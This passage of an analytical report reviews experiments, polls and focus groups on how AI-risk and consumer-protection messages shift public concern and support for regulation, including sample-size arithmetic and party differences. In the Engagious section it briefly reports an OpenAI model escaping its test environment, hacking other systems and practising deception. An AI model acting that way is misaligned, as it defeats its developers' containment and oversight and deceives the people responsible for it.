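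Newcomers' estimates changed the most. The 15 people who had heard a little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points on average, and none lowered them. The estimates of those who had heard a great deal changed by three points. The average estimate among the ten self-described experts fell by four points, but only two of them changed their answers. This suggests that a long conversation can persuade people who haven't made up their minds. But Kestin and Soares acknowledged that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates after the talk, and newcomers may have felt that pressure most.

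The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of extinction risks, used the same design with media material. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes its first study, of American and Dutch participants. In a follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, participants rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after a news item. Concern rose by an average of 1.3 points after items from CNBC and Time, by 0.9 after a Fox News article, and by 0.7 after a Fox News video.

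These increases are much larger than the third of a point that Hoes and Gilardi's headlines added on a ten-point scale. Whole news items may be more persuasive than headlines, and the two studies used different questions, but the missing control group probably accounts for some of the difference. The follow-up also suggests that reputable outlets raise concern more, but this is uncertain because the outlets differed in the content of their items as well as in reputation.

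Differences between messages are easier to interpret than the total rise in concern, because everyone answers the same repeated questions. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about AI risk. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more when the story described an individual victim than when it gave statistics. If the researchers assigned the stories at random, this is good evidence that describing a victim is more effective than giving statistics, though the overall rise isn't good evidence that stories work. The finding is hard to apply to extinction, which has no individual victim to describe yet.

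### Asking people whether they changed

An even weaker design leaves out the first survey and asks people whether a text has changed their minds. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, did this with 100 Americans, who spent an average of three minutes on the survey, including the reading. Each read one of four texts:

- a summary of experts' warnings
- an explanation of how AI systems can follow goals too literally
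- an analogy in which an eight-year-old must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company
- a story about people gradually losing control of AI

Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that influencing people's perception of AI risks is "highly tractable".

Wilson's answer options made that result likely. Participants could say they were less concerned, equally concerned, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Three of the five options meant more concern, so someone clicking at random would report more concern 60% of the time. Wilson scored the options from −1 to 3, so random clicking would average 1.0, compared with his participants' average of 1.5.

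The larger problem, which balanced options wouldn't solve, is that people have to remember what they thought three minutes earlier and judge the difference. Many will instead report how concerned they are now, which is easier. Someone who has worried about AI for years may choose "much more concerned" because "no change" sounds like indifference. Participants can also easily tell what the researcher hopes to hear, particularly if they are his friends. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and he thanked friends and family for putting up with months of talk about AI risks.

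A control group would have shown how much of this was due to the texts. If 50% of people who read a neutral article about AI also said they were more concerned, the texts would account for 29 of the 79 points. If 75% did, the texts would account for only four. The pilot data cannot distinguish between these cases.

Comparing the four texts avoids some of these problems. The story about losing control scored highest for concern, at 1.88, and the explanation of literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. With 25 people per text, the differences were not significant, but the story is worth testing in a larger study with a control group.

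### Concern, policy support and crowding out

Both controlled experiments on catastrophe, one using headlines and the other full articles, found that existential-risk messages modestly raised concern, at least for a few minutes. Neither followed up with participants weeks later. There also appears to be no controlled test of a book or long video about extinction.

Advocates are spending money on such videos anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, an advocacy group, had received just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. These figures measure reach and don't show whether the videos changed viewers' opinions.

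Public opinion has also been changing outside experiments. The Existential Risk Observatory regularly asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many mention AI. This is better than most poll questions on the subject because it doesn't lead people towards AI. The share was 7% in early 2023 and 12% by the middle of that year. It reached 24% in the group's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, based on 300 people, and 34% in its latest update. More people have therefore heard the warning than when Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024. A headline may now have less effect because the warning is familiar, or more because it seems less far-fetched.

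There is much less evidence on policy support. Roniger's articles raised support for a regulator, but her study is a student dissertation with many tests. In the larger 2025 experiment, an article that wasn't about extinction led to a small increase in support for regulation. Together, these results suggest that a warning about AI can increase support for rules to some extent. Nobody has compared warnings about extinction with warnings about schools or jobs on the same policy question, so the results don't show that extinction warnings increase support more.

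Hoes and Gilardi's results make it unlikely that reading about extinction causes people to stop caring about bias or job losses. The Clearer Thinking study also suggests this, since people who worried about one AI danger tended to worry about the others. But people may easily add a worry and still object when asked to rank it, as some did in Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong commentary, goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue. But critics are often talking about institutions, which have limited budgets and time. A senator who spends a hearing on extinction can't spend those hours on biased hiring software, even if both worry the senator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the Zurich result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise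 and regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is sceptical of the distraction argument but grants that messages could distract if they were very abstract, dealt only with systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current harms. Nothing in Hoes and Gilardi's description suggests that their headlines played down current harms, so they may not have tested the kind most likely to distract. *Examining Popular Arguments* also notes that it is hard to attribute a shift of money or attention to extinction talk, because ChatGPT increased both investment in AI and fear of it. Testing the claim about institutions would mean tracking hearings, grants and enforcement cases over several years, which a survey can't do.

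## Safety and consumer-protection messages tested against opposing arguments

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people read a message about AI without seeing an opposing argument. Voters in a real campaign also hear from companies and politicians who want fewer rules, and their replies can cancel the effect of a message that worked on its own. Political scientists call messages that push opinion in opposite directions competing frames.

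### Adding the reply to the test

A full test needs four groups of people, who read the message, the reply, both, or neither. The table shows invented results for two messages in favor of a testing law.

| What people read first | Support without the reply | Support with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 60% | 52% |
| Message A | 70% | 54% |
| Message B | 65% | 60% |

Without the reply, A adds ten points and B adds five, so a campaign that left out the reply would choose A. On a contested issue the more useful measure is

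effect under competition = support after message and reply − support after the reply alone

By that measure, A adds two points and B adds eight. A might depend on an alarming claim that the reply makes people doubt, while B might describe something opponents can't deny.

Measuring how much an opposing argument weakens a message requires large samples, because researchers have to compare two differences, which involves four groups. With *m* people in each group, the margin of error is about 1.96 / √*m*. For groups of 1,000, that is 6.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for a comparison of two groups.

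In the 2020 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, people read the "Pandora's box" warning, the hopeful sentence, both or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, the warning lowered average support for AI by 0.09 when read alone and by 0.04 among people who also read the hopeful sentence. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they are at most a hint that the hopeful sentence offset part of the warning's effect.

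No published experiment on rules for catastrophic AI risk appears to include all four groups. Researchers have instead shown the same people opposing scripts, arguments or policy statements.

### Engagious's dial tests

Engagious tested a script in favor of safety rules and a "techno-optimistic" script against them. It held the first round of sessions on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. By the second round the safety script ran in this order:

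1. Current problems: jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and practiced deception, in the case known by the name of its victim, Hugging Face.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to gain control over others, and AI by itself as a threat to humans.
4. Rules: the Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, laboratories would report worrying incidents, and companies would need a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centers.

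The script therefore opens with familiar worries, including jobs and children, the themes that did best in the MaxDiff ranking. Engagious expected this opening to make listeners more likely to believe what the script then says about catastrophe. It doesn't report testing any other order, so we can't tell from the sessions whether the order mattered.

The expectation was only partly right. In July the script moved from present harms to catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Because the script cited all three men together, the result doesn't show whether conservatives distrusted one of them or doubted anyone who warns against a product they sell.

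In August, an account of the Hugging Face break-in replaced the warnings. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering. The new script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*.

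The August script differed in more than the break-in. Engagious also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users didn't think it was happening to them. The replacement, that AI is dehumanizing, did much better, slightly more so among liberals, and may account for part of the script's greater success.

Conservative participants accepted regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. A campaign that addresses only the conservatives' mistrust, by promising a small and limited agency, might make these liberals more worried.

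Conservatives were more worried than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men made the race argument themselves, saying that American rules would not bind China. Most of these men went on to support a binding international agreement. This suggests that people who make the China argument may favor a treaty rather than fewer rules, but evidence from a handful of focus groups is only tentative.

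The techno-optimistic script failed. Participants didn't believe its promises of rapid gains in health, lifespan, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

That is a weak test of the opposition, though. The arguments Engagious lists are all promises of benefits, and none concerns China, the cost of regulation or conflicting state laws, which are the usual objections to rules. Engagious also describes rewriting the safety script after the first round but mentions no such work on the optimistic one, and a revised script will usually beat an unrevised one.

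Other researchers found that optimism can do somewhat better when it is specific. Among the positive statements that the Institute for Family Studies tested in January 2026, the most popular was one by Altman about faster scientific progress, while broad praise of AI was less popular. Of the voters surveyed, 38% agreed with Altman's statement and 18% disagreed. The other 44% took neither side, and a better optimistic script would have to win them over.

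Engagious doesn't disclose the number of participants, the dial scores, the full scripts or who paid for the sessions. If each of the four groups had ten people, a round would have 40, and the margin of error on a difference between the two rounds would be about 22 percentage points. Without the scores, nobody outside the project can tell whether "sizable" means a difference larger than that. Engagious also says its own side "argued" that participants should be worried, which suggests that the client wanted a case for regulation.

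### Arguments for and against testing AI programs

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presented the opposing case more fully. Its staff brief people on a policy, show them arguments on both sides and then ask for a decision. Experts from each side of the debate review the material beforehand. The questionnaire, published as *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains the full text of every argument and the answers of 1,202 adults surveyed between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

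The main proposal would require tests for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job, medical cover or government benefits. The government or an independent body would run the tests, and a program that failed couldn't go into general use. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. The table shows how many found each argument convincing, with the share who found it very convincing in brackets.

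| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm in advance, as with new drugs | 83% (39%) | Act only on clear evidence, or innovation will suffer | 60% (20%) |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% (40%) | Industry can act faster than government | 64% (22%) |
| A program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | 84% (47%) | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% (20%) |
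| Health insurers used AI to reject claims | 82% (45%) | Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59% (19%) |
| Many programs are biased against minorities, older people and women | 77% (33%) | Federal bureaucrats would insert their own bias | 69% (25%) |

After reading all ten arguments, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it, even though a majority had found each opposing argument convincing. Since 69% found the warning about bureaucrats convincing, at least 48% of respondents (69 + 79 − 100) both found it convincing and favored testing. People can find an argument convincing without being persuaded to take its side, so a campaign that measures only how many people find its message convincing will overestimate its effect.

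The two sides differ more clearly in the share of people who found an argument very convincing, which averages 41% for the arguments in favor and 21% for those against.

The two highest figures in that column, 47% and 45%, are for the arguments that described actual cases, the fraud accusations and the rejected insurance claims. General arguments about prevention and corner-cutting did a little worse. Engagious's experience with the Hugging Face case is consistent with this pattern, as is the earlier finding that stories about individual victims raise concern more than statistics do. The Maryland arguments differ in more than concreteness, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that describing actual cases makes an argument more effective.

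The most effective opposing argument was that federal officials would build liberal or conservative values into the tests, which convinced 69%. The argument that caution would deprive the country of AI's benefits convinced 60%. The argument about officials' values also came closest to the argument it was paired with, within eight points, though that was the weakest argument in favor. Conservatives in the Engagious sessions had raised a similar worry about bureaucracy. Advocates of testing may therefore need to address who runs the tests more than the effect on innovation. The proposal already offers one answer, since it would let an independent body run them.

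None of the five replies mentioned China. The nearest equivalent was in a separate part of the survey, about a treaty to ban weapons that can fire without a human decision. One argument against the treaty said that America shouldn't restrict itself while countries or terrorist groups outside the treaty gained an advantage, and that AI weapons would make fewer errors and keep soldiers safer. About 60% found this argument convincing, yet 74% favored working for the treaty (Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A security argument against restraint therefore didn't overturn majority support on a military question, where one would expect such arguments to be strongest.

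The survey has no group that decided without reading the arguments, so it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. Its final question also pushed nearly everyone to take a side. When respondents rated the testing proposal from 0 to 10, only 70% gave it more than 5, which the questionnaire labels "just tolerable", so at least nine points of the 79% came from people who rated it 5 or lower.

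Support has barely changed across repeated surveys. It was 81% in March 2024, when the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters, and 78% in a national survey of adults in February 2026. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of adults in the 2026 survey favored a new federal agency for AI and 77% favored an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Of these proposals, the treaty is the most closely related to catastrophic risk, though the 2025 briefing also mentioned that risk. It described the fear of uncontrollable AI and added that other experts thought the fear was exaggerated.

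### Opposing policy statements

A quicker method is to skip the arguments and ask people to choose between two short positions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, did this with 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports the following choices:

| Cautious statement | Share | Opposing statement | Share |
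|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in charge, strong oversight, companies accountable | 80% | Fast progress, light rules, markets decide | 10% |
| AI stays under human control and people can stop it | 77% | More independence for AI, for speed and scale | 11% |
| Children and families protected from emotional dependence on AI | 73% | AI free to act as tutor, coach or companion | 15% |
| Companies responsible for harm, with clear safety standards | 72% | Liability only for real negligence and fraud, with light oversight | 15% |
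| No AI monopolies, benefits shared broadly | 69% | Concentration is natural, so don't punish size | 16% |

The first pair is the least fair. Its cautious statement also promised strong privacy rights and protection for children and relationships, so respondents could choose it for any of several popular reasons. The other statement called for avoiding "heavy rules" and leaving safety mainly to engineering and real-world testing, but it mentioned no benefit of faster AI, such as medical advances, jobs or a lead over China. Among people who took a side, 89% chose the cautious statement, compared with 76% when Change Research mentioned a downside of strict rules.

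The pair of messages about children is a better test, because the opposing message cites tutoring and companionship, which are real benefits that a parent might want. The cautious, consumer-protection message still won by 58 points, but this is little evidence of how people view rules for the most powerful systems.

The institute had a direct interest in these answers. Ten days before the survey began, it launched a campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). But that interest alone doesn't explain the direction of the results, because registered voters in a Fox News poll also put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. In the same poll, 77% called government action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to *Voters see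 AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, alternatives to binding rules attracted about 15 points more support when they offered weaker oversight instead of none. No regulation attracted 8% against mandatory standards. Voluntary government review attracted 22%, against 65% for required review, and company-led standards attracted 24%, against 62% for government-led standards. Similarly, in the Maryland survey, 64% found it convincing that industry could handle testing faster than government.

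The same poll gives a rough check on how a competing option affects support. When asked only whether they supported a formal review process before release, 65% of voters said yes and 19% said no. When asked to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter touch, 68% chose the review and 20% the lighter touch. The competing option didn't visibly reduce support, though the comparison with drugs may have raised it. The poll also gave voters no reason to prefer the lighter touch, as a campaign would.

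### Child protection on both sides of the fight over state laws

Much of the argument over AI rules in the United States is about who should make them. President Trump and many AI companies want a single national standard that overrides state laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would hold the industry back. Two polls from December 2025, less than two weeks apart, found majorities for opposite sides.

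The advocacy group Demand Progress published the first poll, a Tavern Research survey of 2,257 likely voters, on 5 December. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to work to block the Republican policy of stopping states from regulating AI. 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member who voted for such a ban. None of the questions Common Dreams describes included the case for a single national rule, so the poll measures opposition to the ban before anyone has defended it. Calling the ban a Republican policy would also have prompted some Democrats to oppose it whatever they thought about AI.

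Fabrizio Ward conducted the second poll, surveying 1,000 registered voters on 15–17 December for the group Building America's Future. Reyner (2025) reported in Newsmax that 53% preferred one national standard set by the federal government and 33% preferred to let each state set its own. She also reported that congressional candidates gain a "decisive political advantage" by supporting a national standard that protects children and empowers parents. But the 53% comes from a question about whether the standard should be uniform, and the article gives neither figures nor wording for the message about children, so readers cannot check from the article whether the claim is true.

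An April memo from the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) appealed to children's safety for the opposite purpose. It reports that 81% of likely voters agreed that Congress should not ban states from passing or enforcing their own laws to protect children's safety and privacy online. Nearly three in five opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation.

Either side can therefore use child-protection messages, just as it can use security language. A parent who wants chatbots tested can accept either a national standard or a state law that requires testing. The message also doesn't specify how strong the rule would be, which matters more for catastrophic risk. A national standard on chatbots for teenagers could satisfy the parent while canceling a state law on testing the most powerful models.

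The polls conflict less than their headlines suggest. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute offered voters a middle option, letting states regulate AI until Congress passed federal legislation. 50% chose it, while 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 14% weren't sure. If Fabrizio Ward had asked the same people to choose between one national standard and separate state standards, the 16% would presumably have chosen the national standard and the 20% the state standards. If the middle group had split 37 to 13 for the national standard, the result would have been 53% to 33% with 14% unsure, exactly what Fabrizio Ward found.

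The match is partly luck, since the samples, dates and wording differ. But it shows that a majority can want a national standard and still oppose stopping the states from acting before one exists. An argument for uniformity probably works only if voters believe a real federal law will come with it.

### Experiments without a reply: bias and jobs

Two groups have run randomized experiments on consumer-protection themes, but neither included an opposing message. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, surveyed 7,867 adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023 and published its methods in May 2026. Participants either read one short message or went straight to the questions.

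The messages were mostly about bias. One said that AI amplifies the bias in society, others blamed companies for putting profit above the public interest, and others appealed to fairness, rights or justice. The researchers measured understanding of bias, confidence that society could reduce it, and support for policies such as audits of training data. The only thing resembling an opposing argument was a reminder that some of the policies might raise taxes, which everyone, including the control group, saw before the policy questions.

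The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, explaining that the data "echo" society's biases, and presenting AI as a matter of justice. The experimental improvements it highlights are in understanding. For example, people who read the justice message saw more clearly that biased AI can harm poorer communities and people of color. Its evidence that such messages lead people towards regulation comes mostly from interviews and focus groups. The second wave compared 12 messages with a control group on several sets of questions, so some of its significant results may be due to chance.

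The bias message might also be a poor way to win an argument about testing. In the Maryland survey, it convinced fewer people than any other argument in favor and faced the strongest opposing argument. But FrameWorks set out to teach people how bias arises, while the Maryland researchers asked which arguments for a specific law people found convincing.

The main difficulty for advocates worried about catastrophe is how FrameWorks defines AI. It recommends adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, people who had thought that AI might take over seemed reassured by this and began to describe it as something humans control. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it leaves room to discuss bias. An advocate of shut-off switches would see it as a competing frame from people who also want AI regulated. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction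 headlines reduce concern about present harms, but FrameWorks' interviews suggest that messages about present harms can reduce concern about catastrophe, at least when they deny that AI has a mind. The reassurance is also incomplete, because a system can escape its developer's control without being conscious.

FrameWorks also found that people tend to see AI as an objective tool and blame any harm on the "bad actors" who use it, so they underestimate the need to regulate the industry. A national-security warning about terrorists fits this view easily. Listeners may accept the warning and conclude that the police should catch terrorists, without wanting new duties for the companies that build the systems.

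Blue Rose Research tested a consumer message about jobs by pooling experiments on more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos shown between January 2025 and March 2026. It measured how much each video increased support for Democrats, and videos offering economic populism about AI did better than videos on other topics.

The example script claims that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and accuses corporations of planning to keep the profits. It promises a guaranteed job for anyone AI replaces, protected income up to $250,000, health care and housing, paid for by the companies and billionaires who profit from AI. The result shows that this package helps Democrats, but not that viewers became more worried about AI or more willing to regulate it, since free health care and taxes on billionaires could produce the same gain without any mention of AI. Blue Rose also doesn't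 describe any video rebutting the script. In a midterm campaign, an opponent would quickly ask where the 75% came from and how much the plan would cost.

Still, Blue Rose's polling suggests that simple reassurance would be a poor answer. Only 26% of Americans trust assurances from political and technology leaders that AI won't put large numbers of people out of work, and 67% distrust them. The claim that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone did a little better, with 36% trusting it and 56% distrusting it. The question attributed both claims to leaders, so people might be more receptive to a small-business owner or a doctor.

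### Replies that the tests left out

The most commonly omitted opposing argument is the one about China. It is absent from the Maryland arguments against testing, the Future of Life Institute's opposing statements and the optimistic arguments that Engagious lists. Yet the trade-off polls discussed earlier suggest that the prospect of losing to China can divide voters who otherwise favor caution. The large margins in this section therefore show that safety messages beat arguments about innovation, markets and bureaucracy, but it is unknown how they would fare against a well-made security argument.

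In another reply, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng attacks organizations that survey the public to find whichever message will turn people against AI. He writes that he respects anyone who sincerely fears human extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He compares the organizations to oil companies that, in his account, spread fear of nuclear power, which slowed its development and led to millions of deaths from air pollution. He also argues that one bad state law could stifle AI development across the country, and he supports a federal law to prevent this.

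Ng's reply gives listeners a reason to discount a message without disputing its facts, and the harm it attributes to excessive caution is easier to picture than lost innovation. None of the tests in this section included the reply. The Engagious sessions would be an obvious target for it, because the script's writers replaced lines that did badly with lines that did well.

His charge is fairest where a claim goes beyond the evidence, as with the forecast that 75% of jobs will disappear. It is weaker against the Hugging Face account, because the break-in really happened. Opponents could still argue, for instance, that a failure during a test calls for more secure testing rather than a new law. A researcher would have to show some people both the August script and that argument, and others only the argument, to find out how much of the script's effect would remain.

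## Differences between Republicans and Democrats

Engagious held separate sessions for conservatives and liberals, and the conservatives were harder to convince with warnings from the heads of AI companies. Campaigns often write separate messages for Republicans and Democrats because of such differences. Polls show what each party already thinks about AI, but a campaign also needs to know whether the parties respond differently to the same message.

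### Party breakdowns in the polls

Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran a national poll in April 2025 on AI regulation and AI's threat to humanity. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the parties in two Pew surveys. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May about the public interest and working with other countries.

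In the table, a positive gap means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Careful approach rather than maximum speed | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| TIME, earlier poll | Policy should prevent AI from quickly becoming superhuman | 80% | 75% | +5 |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% | 51% | −1 |
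| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 53% | 60% | −7 |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% | −12 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put protecting the public interest first | 77% | 83% | −6 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | 48% | 42% | +6 |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% | −5 |
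| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, autumn 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three quarters | About −25 |
| TIME, June 2024 | Ban exports of powerful models to adversaries | 73% | 59% | +14 |
| Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 36% | +18 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | US lead in AI is extremely or very important | 54% | 34% | +20 |
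| Fox News, May 2026 | US should act alone on regulation | About 60% | About 40% | About +20 |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Trying to keep the lead over China is worthwhile | 80% | 53% | +27 |

The columns don't cover quite the same people. Pew and AP-NORC count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Fox News and YouGov report independents separately.

Majorities of both parties told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, most Republicans and most Democrats said it was important to keep AI under human control and protect workers. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach to AI and staying ahead of China, majorities of both parties chose the careful approach, although Republicans were more willing than Democrats to put staying ahead first.

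Republican support for rules may have weakened. Change Research reported majority support for strict rules in each party in March 2025. The firm said only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it in its April 2026 survey, which named China. It didn't publish the party figures, so Republican support could have been a majority or a plurality.

Eichen and colleagues call the parties "of one mind on AI regulation", which overstates their agreement given the 12-point gap between them. They base the claim partly on a statistical model in which party had no significant effect after accounting for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology overlaps heavily with party, so accounting for it removes much of what makes Republicans different from Democrats. The model suggests that a moderate Republican and a moderate Democrat hold similar views, but a campaign that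 writes to all Republicans will still meet more doubt than one that writes to all Democrats.

The clearest disagreement is about competition with China. Republicans are more likely to care about the American lead, by 20 points in Pew's survey and 27 in Change Research's. Democrats are more likely to believe that China is already ahead, by 43% to 30%. So a message about Chinese progress would tell many Democrats something they already believe, on a subject they care less about than Republicans do. Age divided people even more than party in Pew's survey, with 56% of those aged 65 and over calling the lead extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

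Pollsters have found different partisan gaps on whether AI is advancing too quickly. Democrats gave similar answers to YouGov and AP-NORC, but two thirds of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, while only about half told AP-NORC the same a few months later. Excluding undecided Republicans would raise YouGov's figure to about 70% and widen the difference between the polls. Republicans may have moved towards the position of President Trump, who has resisted a slowdown. But different pollsters ran the two surveys, and AP-NORC's inclusion of leaners may have lowered its Republican figure somewhat.

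### Opinion before a message and response to it

These breakdowns describe starting opinion, which can change quickly. In Pew's surveys, a larger share of Republicans than Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI from 2021 until 2025, when the parties were about level. The Democratic share rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. A campaign that used the 2021 figures to decide which party to warn about AI would have been relying on outdated data by 2025.

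More importantly, people's starting opinions don't show how they will respond to a message. Suppose a campaign tests a national-security message in favor of a testing law. The starting shares below are the ones Eichen and colleagues found for strict regulation, and the other numbers are invented.

| Party | No message | Security message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 54% | 57% | +3 |
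| Democrats | 66% | 75% | +9 |

In this example, the national-security message persuades three times as many Democrats as Republicans, although the polls would lead most campaigners to send it to Republicans. Republicans are more supportive of export bans and, in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, were also more supportive of national-security testing. Republicans who care about security may have already heard the argument, while for some Democrats it is a new reason to support a law they were unsure about.

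The quantity that justifies a separate message for each party is the difference between the two effects:

difference in response = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*D*₁ − *D*₀)

*R* and *D* are the shares of Republicans and Democrats who support the law, where 1 marks those who read the message and 0 marks those who did not. In the example, the difference between the message's effects on the two parties is 3 − 9 = −6 points. If the two effects were the same, the campaign could send everyone the same message, even if the parties' initial support was far apart.

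Trump voters preferred the weapons message in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, but the ranking had no control group, so it doesn't provide this number either.

### How many people a party comparison needs

Comparing a message's effect on Republicans with its effect on Democrats requires four groups of people, two from each party, one that gets the message and one that doesn't. With *m* people in each group, the margin of error is therefore 1.96 / √*m*, as in the tests of a message against a reply. For groups of 500, that is 8.8 points, compared with 6.2 points for the message's effect on one party alone.

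An experiment with 500 people per party in each group therefore needs 2,000 partisans, plus any independents. Even then, a message's effects on the two parties must differ by nearly nine points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance, so the six-point difference in the invented example would be too small.

Few messages have effects large enough for the parties to differ by nine points. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which summarizes research for climate campaigners, describes a review of dozens of American persuasion experiments on climate change from the past ten years. The messages moved opinion on average, but the Lab tells campaigners to expect small effects. If a message moves the public by three points on average, and the parties are of equal size, a nine-point difference means something like +7.5 in one party and −1.5 in the other. With groups of 500, researchers could detect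 a difference between the parties only if the message worked well in one and had no effect or backfired in the other.

Smaller differences need far larger samples. For a four-point difference just to reach statistical significance, an experiment needs (1.96 / 0.04)², or about 2,400 people per party in each group, for a total of 9,600 partisans. An experiment of that size would still miss a true four-point difference about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes roughly 4,900 people per party in each group, or 19,600 partisans in all.

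The experiments on AI messages are much smaller. The largest one by Hoes and Gilardi had 4,800 people in four groups. If 40% of each group belonged to each party, there would be about 480 people per party in each group, and a comparison of Republicans and Democrats would have a margin of error of about nine points. Under the same assumptions, Roniger's experiment would have 120 people per party in each group and a margin of 18 points, so party findings from message tests of this size are mostly guesses.

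Testing each party separately can also mislead researchers. Suppose a message raises support by seven points among Republicans and four among Democrats, with 500 people from each party in both the message and control groups. The Republican effect exceeds its 6.2-point margin of error and the Democratic effect does not, so a report might conclude that the message works only on Republicans. But the three-point difference between the effects is well within its own 8.8-point margin, so the results don't show that the parties responded differently.

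Polls need only two groups to compare the parties, but they have fewer people than they seem to. A May 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 1,117 adults, a typical number, of whom 412 were Republicans (±5.9 points) and 486 Democrats (±5.8). The margin on the gap between them is

√(5.9² + 5.8²) ≈ 8.3 points

These margins are wider than the simple formula gives, probably because of weighting, and weighting an experiment would widen its margins too. In a poll of this size, any of the five-to-seven-point gaps in the table could be due to chance, including the Napolitan result, the only one in which Republicans seem more worried than Democrats about light regulation. For the same reason, the equal 75% figures in TIME's poll don't prove that the parties agree exactly. Gaps of 12 points or more are less likely to be due to chance.

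For a larger poll, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,505 adults for Reuters in July and August. The margins of error were ±2.6 points for Republicans and ±2.7 for Democrats, so a party gap of four points would be statistically significant.

### Fitting messages to conservative values

The case for writing separate messages for Republicans and Democrats comes mostly from research on the environment. According to moral foundations theory, people judge right and wrong by several basic concerns, including care for others, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals tend to give more weight to care and fairness, and conservatives more to loyalty, authority and purity. Moral reframing means rewriting an argument around a value that the audience holds.

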